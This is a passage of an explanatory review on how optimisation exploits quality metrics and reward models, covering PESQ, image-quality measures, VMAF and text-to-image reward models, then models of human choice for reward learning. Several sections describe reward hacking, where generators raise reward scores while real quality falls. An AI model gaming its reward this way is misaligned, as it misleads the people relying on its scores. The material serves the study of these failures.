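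The click disrupted PESQ's loudness-matching step, which estimates how loud a recording is from the sum of its squared samples. For a three-second recording of 48,000 samples with an average square of 0.01, that sum is 480. The click alone adds 666², or about 443,600. The estimated loudness depends on the square root of the sum, so PESQ would treat the recording as about 30 times louder than it is. This error makes the later steps greatly underestimate the difference between the two recordings. PESQ misses the click itself because the next step cuts the sound into short stretches that fade in from zero, which multiplies the first sample by zero.

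The fault was therefore in a routine preparatory step, not in the model of hearing. The team repaired it easily by replacing the sum of squares in the trainable copy of PESQ with the 85th percentile of the squared samples, scaled up by the length of the recording. One extreme sample out of 48,000 hardly changes a percentile. The click had almost no effect on the repaired version, whose scores still correlated at 0.973 with those of the official PESQ.

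PESQ could still be exploited without clicks. The PESQetarian had not relied on one, and the team did not trace its high-pitched noises to a particular step, so it is unclear whether they reflect a fault in the hearing model. The team also adjusted every sample of six noisy recordings directly, without a network, keeping the ends fixed to rule out clicks. PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76 while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73, and parts of the noise became louder.

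DNSMOS scores dropped for both networks trained to raise PESQ and for the six recordings adjusted directly, so DNSMOS would have given a useful warning. But this doesn't make a learned measure a safe target. De Oliveira and colleagues cite concurrent work by Close, Hain and Goetze that found similar failures with learned measures, including DNSMOS. POLQA and DNSMOS could expose the PESQetarian because it had not been trained on them.

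### Forty-four networks and 25 judges

The largest comparison of this sort, on images, is *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which began by screening 17 quality measures. For each measure, the researchers started from either random noise or a heavily compressed copy of a photograph and adjusted the pixels to minimise the measured distance from the original. The score improved greatly every time. Optimising a few of the measures recovered the original photograph, but optimising many others made the picture look worse than it had at the start.

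They then kept ten of the 17 and added mean absolute error, which averages the size of the pixel differences and is not based on any model of vision. They trained 44 networks, one for each of these 11 measures on each of four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging a small image, and compressing an image and then reconstructing it. They trained every network first with mean absolute error and then with its own measure, so any difference in the results comes from the second stage. Twenty-five people compared pairs of results beside the original and chose the better one, and the team used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into rankings.

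The table lists the ten measures, which are of several types, in order of their published correlation with people's ratings in the TID2013 database. MS-SSIM applies SSIM at several scales. NLPD imitates early vision, using the same kind of gain control as the LGN model. DISTS, like LPIPS, compares features from an object-recognition network.

| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Typical look after training |
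|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.90 | Ripples beside edges |
| FSIM | 0.85 | Ripples beside edges |
| DISTS | 0.83 | Realistic texture, some leftover noise |
| GMSD | 0.83 | Ripples, wrong brightness |
| NLPD | 0.81 | Blur |
| MS-SSIM | 0.80 | Blur |
| Most Apparent Distortion | 0.76 | White dots |
| CW-SSIM | 0.71 | Blur, repeating patterns |
| LPIPS | 0.67 | Realistic texture, some leftover noise |
| VIF | 0.65 | Exaggerated contrast |

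People preferred images from systems optimised for MS-SSIM or mean absolute error when the task was removing noise, and for DISTS or LPIPS on the other three tasks. Many of the hand-built measures did worse than mean absolute error, and even MS-SSIM was not significantly better than it on any task.

VSI had the highest correlation with ratings on TID2013, but optimising for it produced ripples. LPIPS was among the best training targets despite having the second-lowest correlation. Correlation with ratings was therefore a poor guide to choosing a training target here, partly because TID2013 contains many unusual distortions. On an easier database, all the measures except CW-SSIM had correlations above 0.9.

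The experiment used only 20 test photographs and simple networks, and Ding and colleagues note that other choices of network or starting point could reveal other faults. They also designed DISTS, but one of them, Eero Simoncelli, had helped design NLPD and CW-SSIM, so the team had a stake in both kinds of measure.

### Why the model of early vision produced blur

In the screening, NLPD was one of the few measures that led back to the original photograph, and networks optimised for it produced no ripples or dots. However, its results were too conservative.

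When a network restores a blurred picture and a measure compares its output with the original point by point, the network does best by painting the average of all the possible originals, which looks like blur. Suppose a pixel in a picture of grass was equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). If the network guesses white, its squared error is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 0.5. If it guesses grey (0.5), the error is always 0.25. Ding and colleagues give this explanation for the blur from NLPD, MS-SSIM and mean absolute error.

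People prefer sharp grass, even if every blade is slightly out of place. The early visual system registers the difference between two patches of grass, and a model of that system should too, but viewers don't mind the difference. In the terms of the tea example, NLPD is a model of f, and the networks also needed a model of g. NLPD penalises differences that people would forgive, which is the opposite problem to a blind spot that lets bad images through.

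DISTS deals with this directly. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, describe how it works. Both images pass through VGG, the object-recognition network, which produces hundreds of maps showing where features such as edges occur. DISTS then makes two comparisons for each map. One uses the averages over the whole map, μ_x and μ_y:

texture similarity = (2μ_xμ_y + c) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + c)

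where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.25 and c is negligible, the similarity is 0.8. The other comparison is the same kind of formula applied to how the two maps vary together from place to place. Two photographs of the same lawn have nearly equal averages and very different layouts, so giving weight to the averages makes DISTS tolerant of rearranged grass. The team set the weights by fitting people's ratings and by training DISTS to treat two patches of one texture as alike.

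One example compares a photograph of grass with a compressed copy and with an image of a different patch of the same lawn. People prefer the different patch to the compressed copy. DISTS also scores it higher, but SSIM, VIF, GMSD and LPIPS do not.

DISTS is a hybrid model that applies formulas from SSIM to features from a network. Its tolerance of texture explains its results on all four tasks. Blurring, shrinking and compression destroy detail, and a network trained on DISTS can fill in plausible detail without a large penalty. In denoising, the same tolerance is a drawback because DISTS treats some leftover noise as texture.

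### Blind spots in two pixels

The ripples and white dots have a different cause from the blur. Many measures reduce an image to a smaller set of numbers before comparing it with the original. This mapping can be many-to-one, meaning that different images produce the same numbers and so get the same score, even when people can see the difference between them.

A two-pixel example shows how an optimiser can reach a perfect score with the wrong image. Suppose the original has brightnesses 0.2 and 0.5, and the measure depends only on the step from the first pixel to the second, which is 0.3. The optimiser starts from a bad copy with brightnesses 0.9 and 0.1. The quickest way to correct the step is to lower the first pixel and raise the second by equal amounts, which gives 0.35 and 0.65. The step is now 0.3 and the score is perfect, but both pixels are too bright by 0.15. The average brightness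 has stayed at its starting value of 0.5 because the score doesn't depend on it.

Ding and colleagues saw the same thing with real photographs. Optimising a many-to-one measure worked better when it started from a compressed copy of the photograph than from random noise, because the copy already had roughly the right brightness everywhere.

Both hand-built and learned measures have such blind spots. GMSD, which is hand-built, compares only the strength of local changes in brightness. Its score depends on how much the similarity varies across the image, so an image with the same severe damage everywhere would get a perfect score. FSIM and VSI also rely heavily on the strength of local changes, and Ding and colleagues think this is why networks could produce ripples without being penalised. The learned measures GTI-CNN, DeepIQA and PieAPP failed the screening because their networks discard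 information at each layer. GTI-CNN does this by design, to ignore small shifts and rotations.

In the two-pixel example, recording the average brightness as well as the step fixes the problem. Each pair of pixels then has its own pair of numbers, so only the original gets a perfect score. DISTS does something similar by including the image itself in its list of feature maps.

This is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because the distance between two different images can still be very close to zero. If the measure gives average brightness a weight of 0.0001, an optimiser could make an image far too bright while barely increasing the distance. The eigen-distortions of the previous section are a way to find such changes.

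### Preprocessing before compression

DISTS and LPIPS were the best targets for three of Ding's four tasks, but a different kind of optimiser can exploit them. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, trained small networks to alter photographs just before ordinary JPEG compression, each to raise the compressed photograph's score on one measure. They asked 531 people to choose between photographs compressed with and without the alteration. The table shows how often the altered version scored better on the measure and how often people preferred it.

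| Measure | Type | Measure preferred the altered version | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISTS | Hybrid | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| LPIPS | Learned | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| HaarPSI | Hand-built | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| VIF | Hand-built | 76.3% | 1.3% |

VIF did by far the worst. The result for HaarPSI is less clear, because its average score on these photographs fell by 1%. But for all four measures, the typical alteration made the photograph look worse to people, and the type of measure made no obvious difference.

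These results are compatible with Ding's, because a measure can be a good target for one system and a poor one for another. The networks in Ding's experiment produced the final image, whereas Siniukov's could only change the input to the JPEG software, which may have left fewer real improvements to find.

As with speech, other measures often revealed the tampering. SSIM and a simple score based on pixel error fell when Siniukov and colleagues raised scores on the other measures. These two were the best detectors of tampering, although both are mediocre predictors of what people like. DISTS failed to detect photographs altered to improve their LPIPS scores. DISTS and LPIPS use features from the same network, so they probably share some weaknesses.

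### Netflix's VMAF

VMAF is a measure of video quality that Netflix uses to decide how to compress films. It uses a small learned model to combine hand-built measures, including VIF, into a score that normally runs from 0 to 100. In a Netflix memo, *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, Li (2020) explains why sharpening a video or increasing its contrast raises the score.

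VIF treats the altered image as a copy of the original that has been multiplied by a gain g and mixed with noise. It estimates how much information about the original reaches the viewer's brain through either version, and divides one by the other. For a single patch with no added noise, the ratio is

log₂(1 + g²R) / log₂(1 + R)

where R is the strength of the patch's detail relative to the noise in the visual system. Compression usually removes detail, so g is below 1 and so is the ratio. If someone increases the contrast by half, g is 1.5. With R = 3, the ratio is log₂(7.75) / log₂(4), or about 1.48, so the altered image counts as better than a perfect copy. Another of VMAF's components has a rule for recognising increased contrast, which lets it credit the change as extra detail. The designers of both components meant to reward enhancement. The trouble is that the reward continues after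 the picture has stopped looking better.

In 2020 Netflix released a version of VMAF called NEG, for "no enhancement gain". It caps g at 1 and puts a similar limit on the other component. Li tried both versions on one frame of a test video. The scores below omit VMAF's usual cut-off at 100.

| Frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Brightness levels spread out (histogram equalisation) | 144.0 | 78.7 |
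| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed by software set to maximise VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The last two rows show why this matters to engineers. Google added a setting to its video compression software that adjusts the picture to raise VMAF. The frame compressed with that setting has a higher VMAF score than both the normally compressed frame and the original, but a lower NEG score than either.

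On two sets of videos with only ordinary compression and scaling, capping the gain did not change VMAF's correlation with viewers' ratings. Testing VMAF against those ratings therefore could not have revealed the problem.

Li says that moderate sharpening can please viewers. NEG is meant for comparing compression methods, where engineers want to exclude such gains, and it lowered the sharpened frame's score whether or not viewers would have liked it. VMAF rewards sharpening without a sensible limit, while NEG doesn't reward it at all. If liking for sharpness peaks at a moderate level, as liking for sugar does, a measure of preference would need an ideal point, which neither version has.

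NEG has also failed. Siniukov and colleagues mention that in their earlier work, altering images before a common form of video compression raised NEG as well as VMAF.

Netflix released a new version of VMAF in June 2026. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *VMAF v1* that the old version was too tolerant of blocky compression at low bitrates, partly because it measured lost detail and was less sensitive to added flaws. The new version measures both. Netflix had taken its detail measure from a published method that also measured added flaws, so the designers created this weakness by leaving out half of the method. According to *VMAF explained*, a guide from the video software company Fora Soft, the new version also has NEG built in.

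### Reward models for generated images

An image generated from a prompt such as "a bear playing tennis" has no original photograph to compare it with, so developers use full reward models, usually trained on people's choices between generated images. These models differ in which kinds of image they score highly.

In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared nine reward models on filling in a missing part of an image. For each request, a generator made 16 candidates, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and the generator trained on those pairs. Training with one reward model, HPSv2, produced brighter, busier and more colourful pictures than training with another, PickScore. The team traced the difference to the preference data each reward model had learned from. In a sample of HPSv2's data, GPT-4 rated the winning images 4.1 points more colourful than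 the losing ones, but it found almost no difference in PickScore's data.

The bias that helped differed between generators. BrushNet tends to make vivid pictures and FLUX.1 Fill plainer ones. The table gives GPT-4's ratings of overall quality, out of 100. For the last column, the best and worst candidates were chosen by their average ranking across several reward models.

| Generator | Before training | HPSv2 | PickScore | Average ranking |
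|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet (vivid) | 79.4 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 82.2 |
| FLUX.1 Fill (plain) | 83.9 | 84.7 | 84.2 | 84.6 |

The differences for FLUX.1 Fill are small and the judge is a language model, although a second benchmark gave the same order. This pattern would be expected if people prefer a certain amount of colour but HPSv2's scores simply rise with colour. Adding colour improves a plain picture but spoils a vivid one. As the amount of training data selected by HPSv2 grew, GPT-4's ratings eventually fell, while scores from HPSv2 and other reward models kept rising. Averaging the rankings cancelled some of the bias, but in later tests Yuan and colleagues found that the average was also open to reward hacking.

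Combining reward models doesn't remove a bias they all share. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of an image generator, one on HPS, one on an object detector, one on a model that checks whether the image matches the request, and one on HPS and the detector together. HPS led to oversaturated colours, while the detector and the matching model led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. All four versions also produced warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and, in one case, a person with the head of a bear.

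Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had flaws of this kind and one that had none, and checked which image each reward model scored higher. A tie counts as half.

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 |
| Object detector (Grounding DINO) | 0.58 |
| Matching model (ORM) | 0.56 |
| HPS | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 0.51 |
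| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 0.39 |

HPS did no better than chance, and the two lowest-scoring models tended to prefer the flawed image. Any viewer can see a third arm, so these models are missing a visible flaw. A model of early vision would not fix this, because a well-drawn extra arm has normal edges and contrast, and recognising it as an error requires knowing how many arms people have.

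To address this, the team wrote instructions for a general vision-language model to check whether an image contains unrealistic flaws, then refined those instructions automatically on about 200 examples. This detector scored 0.80 on the same test, though they had tuned it for that task. When they added it to HPS during training, the realism score on a benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but the beauty score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

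### Does a more accurate reward model help?

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that less accurate reward models are easier to exploit. On two sets of human choices, CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a caption, picked the preferred image 60% of the time. HPS picked it 73% of the time, and two newer models, ICT and HP, about 88%. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, a generator's CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while its HPS score fell by 2.8% and its HP score by 4.4%.

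That is a good example of a weak model failing, but it doesn't show that strong models hold up. The falling scores also come from other reward models, not from people. Ba's group created both ICT and one of the two test sets, which may make the newer models look better than they are.

The best evidence on a strong reward model comes from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026). Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained the reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare the outputs of AI systems without knowing which system made which. When they optimised the image generator FLUX.2 against it, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues had measured with text. Optimising against PickScore gave the same result. Even at its best point in training,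 the version optimised against the Arena model alone won only 51% of comparisons with the original generator, with Google's Gemini as the judge. With a different generator, Ideogram 4, it won 27%.

The model had learned from the votes what looks attractive, but rather little about whether an image contains what the person asked for. So Ban and colleagues added two checklists of yes-or-no questions for each request, one for things that should be in the image and one for things that shouldn't. The second list applies only when the request has to be followed strictly, since someone who asks for an Impressionist country road may be happy with flowers beside it. With both lists, FLUX.2's share of wins rose to 64%.

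Training the reward model on more votes also helped, though slowly. With the checklists in place, the win rate was 54% with a reward model trained on 10,000 votes, 61% with one trained on 100,000, and 64% with the full model.

Two faults were still common in the images that lost. The generator added garbled writing that nobody had asked for, and it drifted towards photographic realism when the request was for something like a storybook illustration. The team built a detector for each. If z is an image's preference score relative to the average and v is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the new score is

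z − v × max(z, 0)

An image that scores 1.5 but contains garbled writing drops to 0, and a faulty image that scores −0.5 keeps its score. An image without faults gets no bonus. When the team instead gave points for satisfying the detectors, the share of wins fell from 63% to 53%, presumably because the detectors could then be exploited too.

Most of these figures come from AI judges, but Ban and colleagues also entered their generators on Arena, where people vote. FLUX.2 had a rating of 1133 before training, 1190 with the checklists, and 1202 after the team averaged that version with one trained using the detectors. The 69-point gain means that people would prefer the final version to the original in about 60% of comparisons, and most of the gain came from the checklists. A language model wrote the checklist questions from the wording of each request, without any theory of perception. The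 detectors cover only the two faults that the team had noticed, much as the repair to PESQ covered only the click.

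## Does a better model of how people choose improve reward learning?

Reward models learn from recorded answers, so each assumes something about h, the step from how much a person likes something to the answer they give. Most assume the Bradley-Terry model, which doesn't specify what people judge when they compare two things, how often they answer carelessly, or how a developer can tell a strong preference from a weak one. Some researchers have tried to fill these gaps with theory, while others have tried to change how people answer.

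### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

To train robots and game-playing systems, developers often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. They usually assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with each clip's score equal to S, the sum of the rewards earned in it.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results,

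regret = V(start) − (S + V(end))

where V is the most reward anyone could still earn from a given position. The choice rule stays the same, but a clip's score is now minus its regret.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) has an example in which the two rules disagree. A vehicle on a grid loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. Two clips each start five steps from the goal and last two steps, so the rewards in each clip sum to −2. In one clip the vehicle moves two steps closer to the goal, and in the other it moves two steps away.

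| Clip | V(start) | S | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The summed-reward model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first clip.

When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues measure regret by how much each decision lowers the expected reward. Buying a lottery ticket that costs more than its expected payout therefore has positive regret, even if the ticket wins.

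### What comparisons can reveal

Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons are enough to work out the best behaviour if people follow the regret model, but not always enough if they follow the summed-reward model.

If a learned reward function is two points too high on every step, the vehicle gains a point per step instead of losing one. Both sums in the example rise by four, so their difference stays the same. Under the summed-reward model, no number of comparisons between clips of equal length could reveal the error. But a vehicle that gains a point per step earns the most by never reaching the goal.

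A gamble causes a similar problem. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 points or winning a prize. The risky action is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. People who judge only outcomes, and never make mistakes, rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their answers can't show which action is better. People who judge by regret prefer the risky action when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses.

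The proof assumes that people recognise the best decision when they see it, which is a strong assumption when they are judging a chess move or a long piece of code.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues designed a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each step lost a point or two. They taught people the rules, let them play, showed them pairs of clips, and asked which they preferred. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

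The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to a typical probability of 0.54 for the person's actual choice under summed reward and 0.57 under regret. Regret described people's choices better, though neither model predicted individual answers well.

The team then learned a reward function under each model, computed the best behaviour for it, and scored that behaviour by the game's real rules. This was a small test of optimisation in which the right answer was known. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when there were about 18 to 90 comparisons, but both models always did with about 180 or more. The better model of choice therefore mainly reduced the amount of data needed, as BEAST did in the lottery competition with few problems.

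The comparison was generous to summed reward, because the team had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help that model. With the first batch alone, it led to driving worse than random moves. Two models can therefore differ modestly in how well they predict answers but greatly in how a system behaves when it optimises them.

The distinction currently matters less for chatbots. Developers usually treat a whole answer as a single step, and the two models make identical predictions when both clips start in the same place and run to the end, and chance doesn't affect the outcome. The choice of model matters more for systems that work through many steps, if people judge only part of the work.

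### Changing the people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the model, rather than improving the model to describe people better, as researchers usually do. They used the delivery game again and tried to get some people to choose by summed reward and others by regret.

In one experiment, participants saw each clip's summed reward or regret on the screen. This only shows what is possible, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward function. In another, participants were taught to calculate one of the two quantities and use it. A third changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The summed reward version was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret version was "Which path reflects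 better decision-making?"

| Change | People per group | Aim | Did answers fit the aim better? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 39 to 43 | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| | | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Summed reward | Yes | No, worse |
| | | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| | | Regret | No change | Yes |
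| Question wording | 9 | Summed reward | Slightly | Yes |
| | | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column is based on the team's reading of its learning curves rather than a statistical test, and most of the groups are tiny. The wording had even weaker effects when the team added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. One question pushed people significantly towards the regret model, although the team had designed it to push them towards a different one.

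Training people to add up rewards made their answers more predictable, but the reward function learned from those answers was worse. The team attributes this to the ambiguity described above, since answers based on summed rewards don't determine which behaviour is best. A developer who changes how people answer therefore needs a model that people can follow and whose answers carry enough information to identify the best behaviour.

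People also seem to follow the regret model without training. In the new game, untrained people's answers fit the regret model better than trained people's answers fit the summed-reward model. This supports the 2022 finding, although much of the same team ran both studies and the games were similar.

This approach is harder to judge outside a game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check whether the learned reward was right because they had told participants what each event was worth, but nobody can give raters the true value of a poem. If a developer trains raters to use a particular rule, the raters may ignore something they care about that isn't part of the rule, and the model would still predict their answers more accurately.

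### Rules for choosing a kidney patient

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to learn the shortcuts people use. In earlier interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, some people said they cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. A linear model can't represent that rule, because it treats the step from no dependents to one the same as the step from three to four.

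Their model has two stages. It first passes each feature of a patient through its own learned curve, which may rise steadily, jump at a threshold or stay flat. It then adds up the results and applies a fixed rule such as Bradley-Terry:

P(A over B) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)])

Here hᵢ is the curve for feature i, aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values, and σ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry model. A more flexible version lets one feature change the curves for the others.

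Cousins and colleagues derived this form from general assumptions, including that the order of presentation doesn't matter and that the probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities for A over B and B over C. Together with a technical condition, these two assumptions imply that every choice depends on a difference between two scores. If the effect of changing two features also follows from the effects of changing each alone, the score must be a sum over features. People sometimes break these assumptions, which the team describes as closer to how people would like to decide than to how they do.

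The data came from 15 people in one study and 40 in another, who saw pairs of patients described by four or five features and chose one patient from each pair. The team fitted a separate model to each person and tested it on 30% of that person's choices. The team also simulated five people who used known shortcuts. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Study one | Study two | Simulated people |
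|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.89 | 0.88 | |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Additive curves, free to rise and fall | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The two-stage model and logistic regression are practically tied with real people. The two-stage model has a clearer lead with simulated people, as expected, because the team built them from the kinds of rules that the model can represent.

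The model with additive curves is the most useful comparison because it also gives each feature its own curve. The two-stage model differs mainly in that its curves can't change direction and, for real people, one feature can alter the others. Preventing changes of direction probably reduced overfitting, much as the law of demand helped the travel networks. But this restriction would be wrong for sugar, because liking rises and then falls as sweetness increases.

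The learned curves can also suggest to a developer how a person might be choosing, which accuracy doesn't show. For one participant, the model's accuracy was 0.78, against 0.76 for logistic regression. The model's curves suggested that having any dependents mattered far more than having several, and that extra years of life mattered only for patients with no dependents. But nobody has confirmed that the participant used these rules, and the team says it still needs studies with users. The team also didn't test the models on new kinds of patients or use them as a target for optimisation.

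### KTO and prospect theory

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) brings a theory of choice into the training of language models. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, compared it mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. KTO needs only single answers with a label of good or bad. Both methods use an implied reward,

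r = log(probability of the answer now / probability before training)

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. KTO then assigns each answer a value:

value of a good answer = σ(β(r − z₀))

value of a bad answer = σ(β(z₀ − r))

Here β sets how sharply the curve bends, and z₀ is a reference point, roughly the average implied reward of the model's own answers. Training raises the total value.

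KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and its idea that each further gain or loss matters less. But Ethayarajh and colleagues dropped the theory's treatment of probabilities, replaced its power curve with σ to keep training stable, and left out loss aversion by default. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money, the typical person weighted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. KTO usually worked best when good answers got 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones.

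The next table separates the effect of the formula from that of the data. All trained versions start from the same language model. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| None after initial fine-tuning | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer from each pair | 50.0 | 49.9 |
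| KTO, no reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, logarithmic curve as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, bad answers weighted double | 47.0 | 30.5 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K when both were trained on the same answers, so simpler data can't explain the gain. Keeping only one answer from each pair, which halves the data and removes the pairing, lowered KTO's score by 3.5 points. The advantage of simple labels is that they are cheaper and more plentiful.

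Most of the gain on these tests depends on the shape of the curve. With DPO's logarithmic curve, KTO scored 11 points lower on GSM8K and lost nearly all of its lead. The reference point contributed about 4 points. Weighting bad answers twice as heavily as good ones, which is closer to human loss aversion, made the results worse.

A curve that flattens at both ends reduces the effect of mislabelled examples, an advantage that has little to do with how people value money. Suppose someone has labelled an answer as good, but training has made the model much less likely to produce it, so that β(r − z₀) is −5. The logarithmic curve scales this example's gradient by 0.993. KTO's curve scales it by 0.007, about 150 times less, so a mistaken label would have almost no effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues give this as one explanation for their results, and it fits the evidence that many paid workers guess.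 KTO can also ignore examples that are difficult but correct, so they expect DPO to do better when preferences are clean and consistent.

These scores come from exams, not human judgments. In another test, GPT-4 compared answers from versions of Mistral-7B with reference answers. The KTO version won 65% of comparisons, the DPO version won 60%, and a KTO version trained on one answer per prompt and 72% less data won 63%. Each figure has a margin of about 4 points, so KTO's lead over DPO is uncertain. Without initial fine-tuning, DPO produced much longer, rambling answers, while KTO kept the length about the same.

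All these comparisons come from KTO's designers, who write that the value function for gambles is "almost certainly different" from the one people apply to text. KTO's results are therefore better evidence for using a loss that tolerates bad labels than for prospect theory as a model of how people judge text.

### Learning from how long people take

In the drift-diffusion model, people decide faster when one option is clearly better. Websites can record these times at almost no cost. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, start from a simple consequence of the model. If the decision threshold is 1,

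gap in reward = (share choosing A − share choosing B) / mean decision time

If 76% of people choose A and the mean time is 0.90, the gap is 0.52 / 0.90, or 0.58.

Response times help most when preferences are strong. With a gap of 3, people pick the worse option about once in 400 choices, and with a gap of 5, about once in 22,000, so a developer would need hundreds of choices to see one mistake. But the mean response times are 0.33 and 0.20, and a few dozen answers could be enough to tell them apart. Sawarni and colleagues proved that, for linear reward functions, the error from learning with choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error from using both choices and times grows much more slowly.

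A reward model rarely sees the same pair twice, so it has to estimate the mean time t from similar pairs, and errors in t distort the gap. If t is 10% too high, dividing by it makes the gap 9% too low. Sawarni and colleagues reduce this problem with a rough first guess ρ of the gap and the loss

(Y − (T − t)ρ − rt)²

where Y is 1 for A and −1 for B, T is the recorded time, and r is the gap to learn. If t and ρ are both 10% too high, the result is less than 1% too high, because only the product of the two errors remains.

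In experiments, this loss beat one that used choices alone, including on images from a public collection of human preferences. But the experiments simulated both the choices and the response times, using PickScore, a reward model, in place of people and the drift-diffusion model to generate the times. The results therefore show how much response times could help if the theory were exactly right.

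*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) relies on less of the theory. It sorts each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger reward gaps for the faster ones. A slow reader doesn't distort the training, because the method never compares one person's times with another's. With a single comparison per person, the loss becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. On artificial data with simulated response times, the method needed 17% to 39% fewer comparisons to match Bradley-Terry. Shuffling the times removed the gain. The test on language used agreement between annotators instead of response times.

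### Averaging over people who disagree

Response times could also help when a dataset mixes people with different tastes. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 0.5 and 30% prefer B by 3. On average, raters prefer B by 0.55, but A gets 51% of the choices, so a Bradley-Terry model would rate A slightly higher. This happens because a choice shows only which option someone prefers, not how strongly. Response times reflect that strength. Choices of A take 0.92 on average and choices of B take only 0.56, because most people who choose B strongly prefer it.

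*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference when nobody knows which rater gave which answer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows in theory that a system can't always work out what a new group values from its choices alone, but can if it also has the group's response times. Both methods depend on the drift-diffusion model. If some people are simply hasty, the methods will overestimate how strong their preferences are.

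There is less evidence that recorded response times help. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applied the theory to systems that choose which questions to ask, and Sawarni and colleagues describe the data savings as substantial. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that response times improved predictions in an experiment on choices between money sooner and money later. In the kidney studies, however, the drift-diffusion model with response times was slightly less accurate than logistic regression without them.

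Text is likely to be the hardest case, because a developer would have to subtract reading time from the response time before using what remains to infer preference. ResponseRank compares each person's response times only with that person's other response times, but this doesn't remove differences in reading time between texts unless the developer also groups the texts by length and difficulty.

### When the theory is wrong

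A reward model built on a detailed theory of choice can be confidently wrong if the theory is slightly off. Suppose a rater prefers A to B by a reward gap of 10 but guesses at random on 2% of pairs. They choose A 99% of the time, while the Bradley-Terry model predicts more than 99.99%. A developer who uses that model will infer a gap of 4.6. An error of about one percentage point in the predicted choice rate therefore cuts the inferred preference by more than half.

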